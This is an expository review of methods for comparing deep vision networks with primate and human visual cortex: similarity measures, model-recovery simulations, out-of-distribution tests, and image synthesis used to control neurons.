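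The split showed more about the cortical areas than about the networks. Networks predicted V2 responses better for textures than for noise, with no such difference in V1. In V4, scores fell sharply for windows larger than 1.6 degrees of visual angle. The networks mostly shared these patterns, so they seem to succeed and fail on the same types of image. Their nearly equal scores are therefore less likely to come from strengths on one type of image offsetting weaknesses on another, at least for AlexNets and these image types.

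### When RSA and CKA disagree with regression

Regression can rescale a network's features, but RSA and CKA take them as they are. They can therefore rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Suppose the neurons respond with equal variance along three uncorrelated patterns, and two networks represent those patterns as follows:

| | Neurons | Network E | Network F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along pattern 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
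| Variance along pattern 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Variance along pattern 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Neural variance that regression can predict | | 100% | 67% |
| CKA with the neurons | | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Regression scores network E higher because it contains all three patterns, though two are weak. CKA scores network F higher because its two patterns have the right strength. With few training images or a large penalty, regression might miss E's weak patterns and score F higher too. Neither ranking is wrong, because regression reflects what information a network contains and CKA reflects how prominent that information is.

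*Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* provides a partial example in macaques, comparing several learning rules in a small network. The best RSA matches to V1 and V2 (0.27 and 0.21, corrected) came from spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that changes each connection according to the relative timing of activity on its two sides. Ordinary training on object categories did not improve the network's RSA match to V1 or IT. Using regression, however, Yerxa and colleagues found that training an AlexNet on object categories modestly improved its V1 score, and Canatar and colleagues found that training clearly improved the match to IT.

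The networks and their training images also differ between these studies, so the results don't directly show that the measures disagree. Researchers can attribute a different ranking to the measure only if they apply both measures to the same stages of the same networks. When Elmoznino and Bonner did this, high-dimensional networks matched IT better by both RSA and regression. But Qian and colleagues cite work by Soni and colleagues showing that the choice of measure can change the conclusions about which networks resemble the brain. Whether measures disagree therefore seems to depend on the networks and the question.

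RSA rankings can depend on how the analyst scales the units as well as on what the network represents. In the small network's original results for human V1, the untrained version had a correlation of 0.076, against 0.034 after ordinary training. According to the paper's correction note, a re-analysis with standardized units found a slight advantage for the trained version instead. Standardizing only shifts and rescales each unit, so it would not change the predictions of an unpenalized regression with an intercept and enough images.

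### How flexible should the map be?

Researchers disagree about how much a map should be allowed to change a network's features before they are compared with the brain. In *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping*, Anand, Sen and Roy (2021) propose a highly flexible nonlinear map, a neural network trained on recordings. One-to-one matching and soft matching allow much less change.

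Flexible maps usually predict neurons better, and a linear map may give too low a score to a network whose responses differ from the brain's only by a simple nonlinearity. But part of the score can also come from the flexible map rather than the network. For example, the attention module that improved predictions of the THINGS recordings may read out the network's information better, do some of the visual processing itself, or both.

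Strict maps avoid this problem, but they can fail even between two animals. If soft matching cannot align the same area in two mice, a low soft-matching score for a network does not show that it is a poor model of a mouse. Thobani and colleagues argue that such a map is also bad at telling different things apart, because it makes everything look dissimilar. They measure this with the silhouette score

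s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects, and b the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas. Suppose a linear map gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, so that s is 0.75. A stricter map might raise b to 0.9 but also raise a to 0.7, and s would fall to 0.22. A very flexible map might lower a to 0.15 and b to 0.4, for a score of 0.63. In mice and humans, soft matching did worse on this measure than ridge regression.

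This is a good argument against assuming that a stricter map is a better test. It does not prove that the map with the highest silhouette score is best for comparing networks, because brain areas may not differ from one another in the same ways that networks do. A map could separate V1 from V4 and still fail to distinguish two networks that both resemble V4.

The amount of data also affects which map looks best. A flexible map needs many images to fit, so it may score lower than a simpler one even if it describes the relation between animals more accurately. Thobani and colleagues could not test a deep network as the map for their human data because 1,000 images were too few. Their results leave open whether the strictest adequate map is close to linear or larger datasets would favour a more flexible one.

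Linear regression predicted Muzellec and Kar's two macaques from each other similarly well, which suggests that it treats both directions alike. This does not show whether a stricter map would predict one monkey from the other just as well, or whether a nonlinear map would do better. The size of the THINGS recordings would make them well suited to testing this.

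## Simulations in which the correct network is known

With macaque recordings, nobody knows which network, if any, is the right model, so researchers can't check whether a ranking is correct. A model-recovery test creates a case with a known answer. Researchers treat one network's activations as if they were brain recordings, then fit and score every candidate in the usual way to see whether the network that produced the data scores highest. They repeat this with each network as the source of the data. The recovery accuracy is the share of simulations in which the correct network scores highest. With 20 candidates, guessing would give 5%.

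Two other simulation studies had no correct candidate network to identify. Elmoznino and Bonner simulated networks to find out when dimensionality matters, and Cloos and colleagues optimized artificial data that did not come from a network.

### Six architectures without noise

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) began *System Identification of Neural Systems* with the observation that different networks get similar scores. They scored 15 networks on Brain-Score's macaque recordings, and the standard deviation across networks was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. Either the networks were equally good models or the comparison could not distinguish them.

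To find out, they used six architectures as stand-ins for the brain: the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, the recurrent CORnet-S, the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and MLP-Mixer-B/16, which combines image patches through fully connected layers. They took 3,000 units from each layer and recorded their responses to 3,200 object images of the kind used in the IT recordings. The candidates were the same six architectures. Five were trained on the same photographs as their stand-ins but from different random starting weights, while the Mixer candidate had exactly the same weights as its stand-in.

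These conditions are much easier than those of a real experiment. The responses contained no noise, and Han and colleagues estimate that sampling a layer as sparsely as electrodes sample the cortex would leave at most about 200 units.

Each candidate's score was the median correlation of its best layer, using ridge regression. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers of the networks standing in for the brain, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some ResNet18 layers, the highest scorer was CORnet-S, which is recurrent. That result would lead a researcher to infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 does not have.

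In other layers, the correct architecture was not significantly better than some of the wrong architectures. This result may be too pessimistic. Han and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which treats the two networks' scores as separate samples, although both networks predicted the same 3,000 units. A paired test would detect smaller differences, but it would not change the cases in which a wrong architecture had the higher median.

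CKA did better on the same task. The correct architecture had the highest CKA for every stand-in. Some other architectures came close, but the margin was large when the comparison included all the units.

AlexNet also predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, which is puzzling. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, partly because many of the macaque sites pool several neurons and may be easier to predict than single units. But if the correct architecture gets only a moderate score, a wrong one can more easily match that score.

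### Recovering layers and families

Thobani and colleagues used a simulated population to find a reason for such moderate scores. They trained copies of an AlexNet from different random seeds, gave the units a smooth nonlinearity and Poisson-like noise, and predicted one copy's responses to ImageNet photographs from another's. Ridge regression predicted the middle layers only moderately well, even from the matching layer of the other copy.

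Thobani and colleagues' zippering map, which accounts for the nonlinearity, predicted much better when it used the nonlinearity's exact form. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses did not do substantially better than this map, so there was probably little left to gain. The map also distinguished layers better than ridge regression did. This was a successful recovery, but the layers all came from one architecture. Thobani and colleagues also caution that different random seeds may not produce the kind of variation found between real brains.

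*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similarity measures can recover a network's family. It compared 35 vision networks with one another, grouping them by architecture and by whether their training used labels. A good measure should score two networks from the same family as more similar than two from different families. The paper summarized this separation as d′, the difference between the average within-family and between-family similarities divided by their typical standard deviation.

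| Measure | d′ | Chance that a same-family pair scores higher than a mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 93% |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 90% |
| Procrustes (rotation only) | 3.03 | 90% |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 81% |

Regression was the weakest of the four but well above the 50% expected by chance. Soft matching did well here, though it was worse than regression at distinguishing layers in Thobani and colleagues' simulations. The best measure therefore seems to depend on what it is used to recover.

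*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also found that measures of geometry or unit tuning separate families much better than measures of linearly accessible information do. It suggests that this may be because such information is more consistent across families. Wu and colleagues similarly acknowledge that networks from different families sometimes converge, in which case low separation would be correct.

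### Recovery from simulated human judgments

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a larger recovery test with realistic variability. They simulated human similarity judgments rather than macaque neurons. In the simulated task, people see three THINGS photographs and pick the odd one out.

They took the features X from each network's final representational layer and fitted a matrix W that transforms them. The similarity of two images is then an entry S of the Gram matrix of XW. For images a, b and c, the probability that a is the odd one out is

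exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T))

so a is the likely choice if b and c are similar. The number T sets how random the choices are.

Avitan and Golan fitted W to 4.5 million human choices for each of 20 networks. They set T so that the simulated choices would be as inconsistent as real ones, where the majority choice of other participants predicts a person's answer only 67.8% of the time. They used one fitted network to generate choices for new sets of three images, then fitted a new W to these choices for each of the 20 networks, including the one that generated them. They tested the networks on images that were not in the training set. They ran 600 simulations for each of 18 dataset sizes.

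Recovery accuracy was below 20% with a few thousand training choices, below 50% with 100,000, and still below 80% with 4.2 million. Adding ten more networks lowered it to about 70%. Accuracy in identifying the type of training alone (with labels, without labels, or with images and text) was just 73.7%. Reducing every network to 500 principal components did not help, so differences in the number of fitted weights did not explain the errors.

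The errors also favoured certain networks. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP often won on data that other networks had generated, while four networks ranked below second place, on average, on their own data. Because of this bias, a win can be weak evidence that a network is correct. Suppose each of 20 networks is equally likely to be correct, and one of them always wins on its own data but also wins 10% of the time on data from each of the others. When that network wins, the chance that it is correct is only 1/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or 34%.

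Avitan and Golan linked the errors to two properties of the networks. One was how much fitting to human judgments had changed a network's geometry. Networks that had changed a lot were worse at predicting data from other networks, and their own data were easier for other networks to predict. The penalty on W may contribute, because it favours leaving the geometry unchanged. Networks that start far from human judgments need a large transformation to produce human-like choices, and they have to relearn it from the simulated data.

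The other property was effective dimensionality. Networks with a higher effective dimensionality after the fit were harder to recover. Regression theory suggests why. In the earlier example, even if network A had generated the data, network B would score higher with 100 training images because its regression has fewer directions to learn.

Restricting W made the correct network easier to recover but made the predictions less accurate. With the unrestricted W, several networks predicted the real human choices almost as well as the noise allowed, and none was significantly better than the rest. The simulations show that a tie like this can occur even when the networks' original geometries differ.

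Avitan and Golan stress that the recovery percentages do not apply to macaque recordings. Each human choice is one of three options, while an electrode array gives a graded response at a hundred or more sites for every image. In both cases, though, a flexible linear fit can hide differences between networks. To measure how serious this problem is for IT, researchers could fit each network to real recordings, use it to simulate noisy responses at the same 168 sites, and refit all the candidates to the simulated responses. Han and colleagues' test did not include the initial fit or the noise.

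### Noise, sites and images

Noise makes recovery harder by shrinking the gap between the correct network and its rivals while making the estimate of that gap less precise. Suppose the correct network's predictions correlate at 0.85 with a site's noise-free response, a rival's at 0.80, and the two sets of predictions at 0.90 with each other. For roughly Gaussian responses to 320 test images, this gives:

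| Noise ceiling | Expected gap in correlation | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no noise) | 0.050 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.035 | 1.7 |

Dividing by the ceiling would restore the gap to 0.05 but would increase its standard error by the same factor. Averaging over sites reduces the standard error, though less if their noise is correlated. Maier and colleagues' statistical model of recordings would be a good basis for realistic simulations, because it allows for noise that sites share and for signals whose strength changes from trial to trial.

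Noise does not always prevent recovery of the correct model. Avitan and Golan describe a study by Schütt and colleagues that treated cortical areas as the competing models and used realistic, subsampled brain scans and calcium-imaging data. RSA recovered the correct areas without any fitting.

The same architecture learns somewhat different features when trained from different random starting weights. *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* describes this variation as a largely overlooked source of noise in comparisons with the brain. A recovery test with one trained copy per architecture could therefore pick the wrong architecture by chance.

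Regression predicts each site separately, so adding sites makes the average more precise but does not improve any one prediction. Going from 168 independent sites to 3,000 would cut the random error due to site sampling to about a quarter of its size. CKA compares whole geometries, so adding sites also improves the estimate of the brain's geometry.

It also matters which neurons the sites cover. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) found that small samples from a limited part of a population, in some cases only 1% of it, could largely reproduce the alignment scores of the whole. A high score from one electrode array may therefore reveal little about the neurons the array missed.

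Han and colleagues also compared types of images using an identifiability index, which is the difference between the correct architecture's score and the average score of the others, divided by their sum. Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 would give 0.14. The index was lower for textures and noise than for object images or photographs, even in the early layers that would correspond to V1 and V2. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other type, which could explain part of the difference. Photographs collected from the web worked at least as well as ImageNet photographs, although all the networks had trained on ImageNet.

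### When the correct network is not a candidate

No existing network is an exact model of the macaque brain, so a more realistic test leaves the correct network out of the candidates. Han and colleagues ran this test with 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers as candidates. They used a VGG13, a ResNet34 or a ViT-L/16 in place of the brain and asked whether candidates of the same type as that network would score higher on average.

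Scores within each type varied widely. The number of layers with no significant difference between the two types was:

| Stand-in for the brain | Regression | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1 | 7 |

CKA had identified every architecture when the correct one was among the candidates, but here it separated the types in fewer layers than regression did. A method that can identify the correct network may therefore not find the most similar one when all the candidates are wrong.

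Failures in simulation limit what we can conclude from a near-tie on real recordings. If regression cannot distinguish ResNet18 from CORnet-S even without noise, similar scores on IT cannot show that recurrence is unimportant there. CKA identified the correct architecture from the same kind of data, which suggests that the two networks' geometries did differ and that regression missed the difference. Large gaps in score are still informative, because the failures in simulation mostly involved networks with close scores.

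If the comparison could always identify which candidate network had generated simulated data, a near-tie on brain data would be more informative, but it would not prove that any candidate matches the brain. Some candidate always has the highest score, even if all are poor models. Two candidates can also be equally far from the brain in different ways, and they would then tie even if the comparison could perfectly identify each from its own data.

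*Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 networks with human brain data. In almost all visual areas, the best network predicted responses at least as well as another person's brain did. But networks with equivalent scores differed sharply in whether they reproduced an area's pattern of similarity to all the other areas, and even top-ranked networks often did not.

Prior information about a circuit's structure can help researchers identify its connections. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose wiring was known. With such information, the researchers found a model that matched the sign and relative strength of the true connections between two groups of neurons. Another of their models produced oscillations that the true circuit did not have. Han and colleagues likewise recommend testing a network's architecture separately against anatomy,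 instead of inferring it from how well the network predicts responses.

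## Tests with new images: generalization, synthesis and control of neurons

Most predictivity scores come from photographs or textures that were not chosen to bring out differences between networks. Some experiments instead test fitted encoding models on images unlike those used for the fit, or on images made to test the models. These experiments have revealed large differences between networks with nearly equal scores.

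### Why photographs may not separate two networks

Suppose a neuron's response depends on the overall shape in an image but not on its fine texture. The two features are uncorrelated across ordinary photographs, with a variance of 1 for shape and only 0.01 for texture. Encoding model G has the correct weights, 1 for shape and 0 for texture. Encoding model H also has a weight of 1 for shape, but a weight of 2 for texture.

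The two models' predictions for a typical photograph differ by only about 0.2, because texture has a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs. H's predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the noise-free response. If noise in the recordings has the same variance as the noise-free response, the expected correlations with the recorded responses are 0.71 for G and 0.69 for H. On an image with a texture value of 2, however, the predictions would differ by 4, four times the standard deviation of the neuron's response to photographs.

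For uncorrelated features, the variance of the difference between two models' predictions is

Σ λ_i (g_i − h_i)²

where λ_i is the variance of feature i across the images, and g_i and h_i are the two models' weights for it. Even a large difference in weights has little effect if λ_i is small. The same formula applies to networks with different features if we pool the features of both and use the principal components of the pool, which are uncorrelated. More photographs of the same kind would measure the difference in predictions more precisely but would not make it any larger.

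### Predicting responses to a different kind of image

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, tested whether a fitted regression still works when the test images differ systematically from the training images. They recorded from 640 electrodes in seven monkeys, mostly in central and anterior IT, and used 8,233 different photographs over 109 sessions. For each session, they ranked the photographs by a simple property such as contrast, held out the top quarter, and fitted a ridge regression to the rest. They also held out a random quarter for comparison.

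The team tried this with five properties (hue, saturation, intensity, colour temperature and contrast) and eight networks, including a ResNet-18, a vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP. Every network did worse on the unusual photographs, explaining only 20% to 66% as much variance as on the randomly chosen ones. At those ratios, a correlation of 0.60 would fall to between 0.27 and 0.49. Scores also fell when the team held out the bottom quarter or used an intermediate stage of the network.

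Scores fell further when the test photographs were less like the training photographs. Madan and colleagues measured the distance from each test photograph to the closest training photograph, using the features of a ResNet-18, and averaged these distances over the test set. Across all splits by image property, this average had a rank correlation of −0.45 with the score. This makes sense because ridge regression builds each prediction from the new image's inner products with the training images.

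The photographs probably resembled those that the networks had trained on, so the drop is more likely due to the fitted weights than to networks failing on unfamiliar input. Part of the drop may have neither cause, because photographs that are all high in contrast may evoke a narrower range of responses, which lowers the correlation even if the prediction errors are no larger.

Madan and colleagues got their lowest figure from a vision transformer on highly saturated photographs and their highest from CLIP on photographs with a high colour temperature, so the two figures do not compare the networks directly. A spread that wide could easily reorder networks that are nearly tied on random splits, but the team did not compare the networks' rankings on ordinary and unusual photographs. They knew of only one earlier study of the question, in which Ren and Bashivan (2023) compared how well models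 fit neural responses to two types of image.

Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, made a more drastic change, disrupting the appearance of moving objects while preserving the structure of their motion. Human perception and macaque IT remained robust, but most video recognition networks generalized poorly. Predictive world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop, generalized well and also matched IT most closely. The new stimuli thus separated types of network by whether motion information survives a change in appearance. In IT, early responses were dominated by appearance, while later ones represented motion regardless of appearance. No network reproduced this shift.

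### Making images that control neurons

Researchers can also use an encoding model to design the test images. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to create images that should drive chosen sites in V4. The images pushed most of the sites beyond their naturally occurring firing rates. The team could also control sites independently, but only partly when the sites responded to overlapping regions of the visual field. DiCarlo told MIT News that such models are already useful whether or not anyone understands how they work.

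*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to IT. The researchers changed natural images in ways meant to modulate chosen groups of neurons, and the measured effects agreed quantitatively with the predictions.

Success with one network does not show that other networks with similar scores would do as well. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained version. They recorded from regions of IT that respond strongly to faces in two macaques and used each network to fit an encoding model to the responses to 800 photographs. For many sites, the two networks predicted the responses to held-out photographs almost equally well.

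The researchers then chose the five most reliable sites in each monkey and ten starting photographs. Using a technique called feature accentuation, they changed the pixels of each photograph until the encoding model predicted a chosen level of response. This gave a series of 11 images per photograph, with predictions ranging from below to above the response to the original. They showed the images to the monkey the next day and correlated the intended responses with the recorded ones:

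| | Standard ResNet50 | Adversarially trained ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Second monkey | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The adversarially trained network's images seemed to emphasize the contours of faces, while those from the standard network relied more on local textures such as hair and fur.

Each network was tested on its own images in this experiment, so one set might have driven neurons more effectively. Prince and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by testing both networks on the same images. They made "controversial" images, for which one encoding model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses, and the result was consistent in the second monkey. Ten sites in face-selective regions are a small sample, but the two networks differed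 greatly in how well they controlled neurons, even though they were nearly tied on photographs.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, described a larger study with five macaques, recordings from V3, V4 and anterior IT, and ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, some of them adversarially trained. The researchers fitted the models using about 1,000 photographs and chose the best-predicting layer for each recording channel. Most of the networks other than AlexNet predicted responses to held-out photographs similarly well, but their synthetic images looked very different. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for some channels. The benefit of adversarial training therefore extends beyond ResNets and face-selective regions.

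Some target firing rates lay far outside a neuron's normal range, according to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). This makes control a demanding test, but it also means a network can fail and still be a good model of responses to everyday scenes.

### Why a good predictor can fail at control

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains these failures with linear regression. A prediction is the inner product w·x of the weights w and the image's features x. To control the neuron, the experimenter changes x in the direction of w, which raises the prediction fastest. If w contains an error in a direction where photographs barely vary, the error hardly affects predictions for photographs, but following w changes the synthetic images'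 features in that direction too.

The effect can be large. Suppose an experimenter uses models G and H to synthesize images that should raise the neuron's response by 5. Model G's image increases shape by 5, and the response rises by 5. Model H weights shape by 1 and texture by 2, so its image changes texture twice as much as shape. Increasing shape by 1 and texture by 2 raises H's prediction by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the neuron's actual response rises by only 1. The image is also very unnatural, because its texture has shifted by 20 standard deviations.

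Suppose the experimenter uses each model to make 11 images, with intended responses from 5 below the starting level to 5 above it. H's images still change the neuron's response in the right order, but only a fifth as much as intended, so noise obscures more of the effect. With the same noise as before, the correlation between intended and recorded responses would be about 0.95 for G and 0.53 for H, even though the two models' scores on photographs differed by only 0.02.

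Errors are largest in directions with little variance because the training images provide little information about them. In an unpenalized regression with p training images and noise of variance σ², the typical error in the weight of a feature with variance λ is roughly

σ / √(pλ)

With 25 images and σ = 1, this gives errors of 0.2 for shape and 2 for texture. Noise could therefore easily produce a texture weight like H's. Both errors change the prediction for a typical photograph by 0.2, so testing on held-out photographs doesn't reveal that the texture error is ten times as large as the shape error.

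The theory also accounts for two other findings from the control experiments. First, networks that failed at control tended to change fine detail at high spatial frequencies, which accounts for little of the variance in natural images and had less effect on the neurons. Second, some of these networks could still predict which of the other networks' images would work. In the example, G's image changes only shape, so H correctly predicts that the response will rise by 5.

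This assumes that the neuron responds mainly to features that vary in natural images. If it also responded strongly to texture, H's weights could be better, and we couldn't tell this from photographs alone either. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory to predict which weights are most prone to error, given the number of training images, number of features and amount of noise.

A ridge penalty should reduce the problem because it shrinks the weights of low-variance features most. With 25 images and a penalty of 1, H's weights would shrink from 1 and 2 to about 0.96 and 0.4. An intended rise of 5 would then produce an actual rise of about 4.4. The larger control study already used ridge regression, so errors in the weights may not fully explain why standard networks did poorly.

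Another possible reason is how networks compute features from pixels. The example assumes the experimenter can set features directly, but feature accentuation changes pixels. In a standard network, tiny pixel changes can alter the features greatly with little effect on a neuron. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity, so it could improve control even if the regression weights were no more accurate. Fitting each network with several penalties and several numbers of training images would help separate the two explanations.

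If synthetic images made from two model stages differ in how well they control neurons, the stages' representational geometries must also differ. Two stages with the same inner products between their responses to all possible images would give the same ridge predictions, so feature accentuation would produce the same synthetic images from both. But the geometries might differ only on synthetic images, so a difference in control does not show that they differ for ordinary photographs.

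### Controversial stimuli and human judgments

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used controversial stimuli to compare networks with human judgments instead of neural recordings. People and networks nearly all identify ordinary handwritten digits correctly, so their answers do not show which network works most like human vision. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says the team made images that one model confidently classified as, for example, a 3 and another as a 7. They did this for every pair of models and every pair of digits, then asked people which digits they saw.

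Models that learn only to tell digits apart could not explain people's answers. Kriegeskorte concludes that human vision also uses generative computations, which compare an image with an internal model of what each digit can look like.

The 2020 study also used small colour photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the 2020 study paired a standard network with an adversarially trained one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network. Images made from two adversarially trained networks were often unrecognizable. Such images show that the networks differ from people, but show little about where people and networks draw the line between two categories.

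Reznik and colleagues therefore searched for controversial stimuli among the outputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet. For two classifiers and two categories A and B, they minimized

−log f₁(A) − log f₂(B)

where f₁(A) is the probability that the first classifier assigns to A, and f₂(B) the probability that the second assigns to B. Both must be high for the sum to be low. Two probabilities of 0.9 give 0.21, while 0.99 and 0.10 give 2.31. The team made 1,008 images from four adversarially trained classifiers and eight categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people chose between the two categories for a subset of the images, so that each image received ten judgments.

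On images made with a given classifier, that classifier's choice matched a person's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, depending on the classifier. The majority choice of other people matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average about 50% because the two in each pair always chose different categories, so exactly one of them matched each human choice. The result therefore shows that none of the classifiers was clearly better than the others, but it doesn't show that their choices were unrelated to human vision.

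Testing 17 other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the images, gives a fairer measure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore helps networks control macaque neurons but does not give them human category boundaries. These findings are compatible because the control experiments fit new weights to neurons, whereas the human test uses each network's own classification layer. A mismatch in classification could come from that layer even if the earlier features closely resembled those of the brain.

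### Model metamers

Unlike a controversial stimulus, which shows where two models' predictions conflict, a metamer shows what a single model is insensitive to. A model metamer is an image that differs from a natural image but produces the same activations at some stage of a network. If people don't recognize the metamer as the same thing, the network has discarded information that people use.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used this test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Reznik and colleagues cite the study, along with others, as evidence that images designed with adversarially trained networks have effects that carry over to human behaviour.

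A metamer tests a network's features in a way that does not depend on fitted weights. At the matched stage, the network has the same activations for the natural image and its metamer, so every regression from that stage predicts the same response to both. If IT neurons responded differently to the two images, no choice of regression weights could correct the network's predictions. Tests on people cannot show whether IT neurons respond differently, and a pair of matching images does not show how the network arranges other images in its feature space.

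*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) applies the idea to complete encoding models of human fMRI responses, including the fitted weights. It examines which image changes preserve one model's predictions, and whether they also preserve the predictions of models from other families. An encoding model has more metamers than the network inside it, because changes in the features can cancel out in the prediction. For example, raising shape by 2 and lowering texture by 1 leaves model H's prediction unchanged but would raise the neuron's response by 2.
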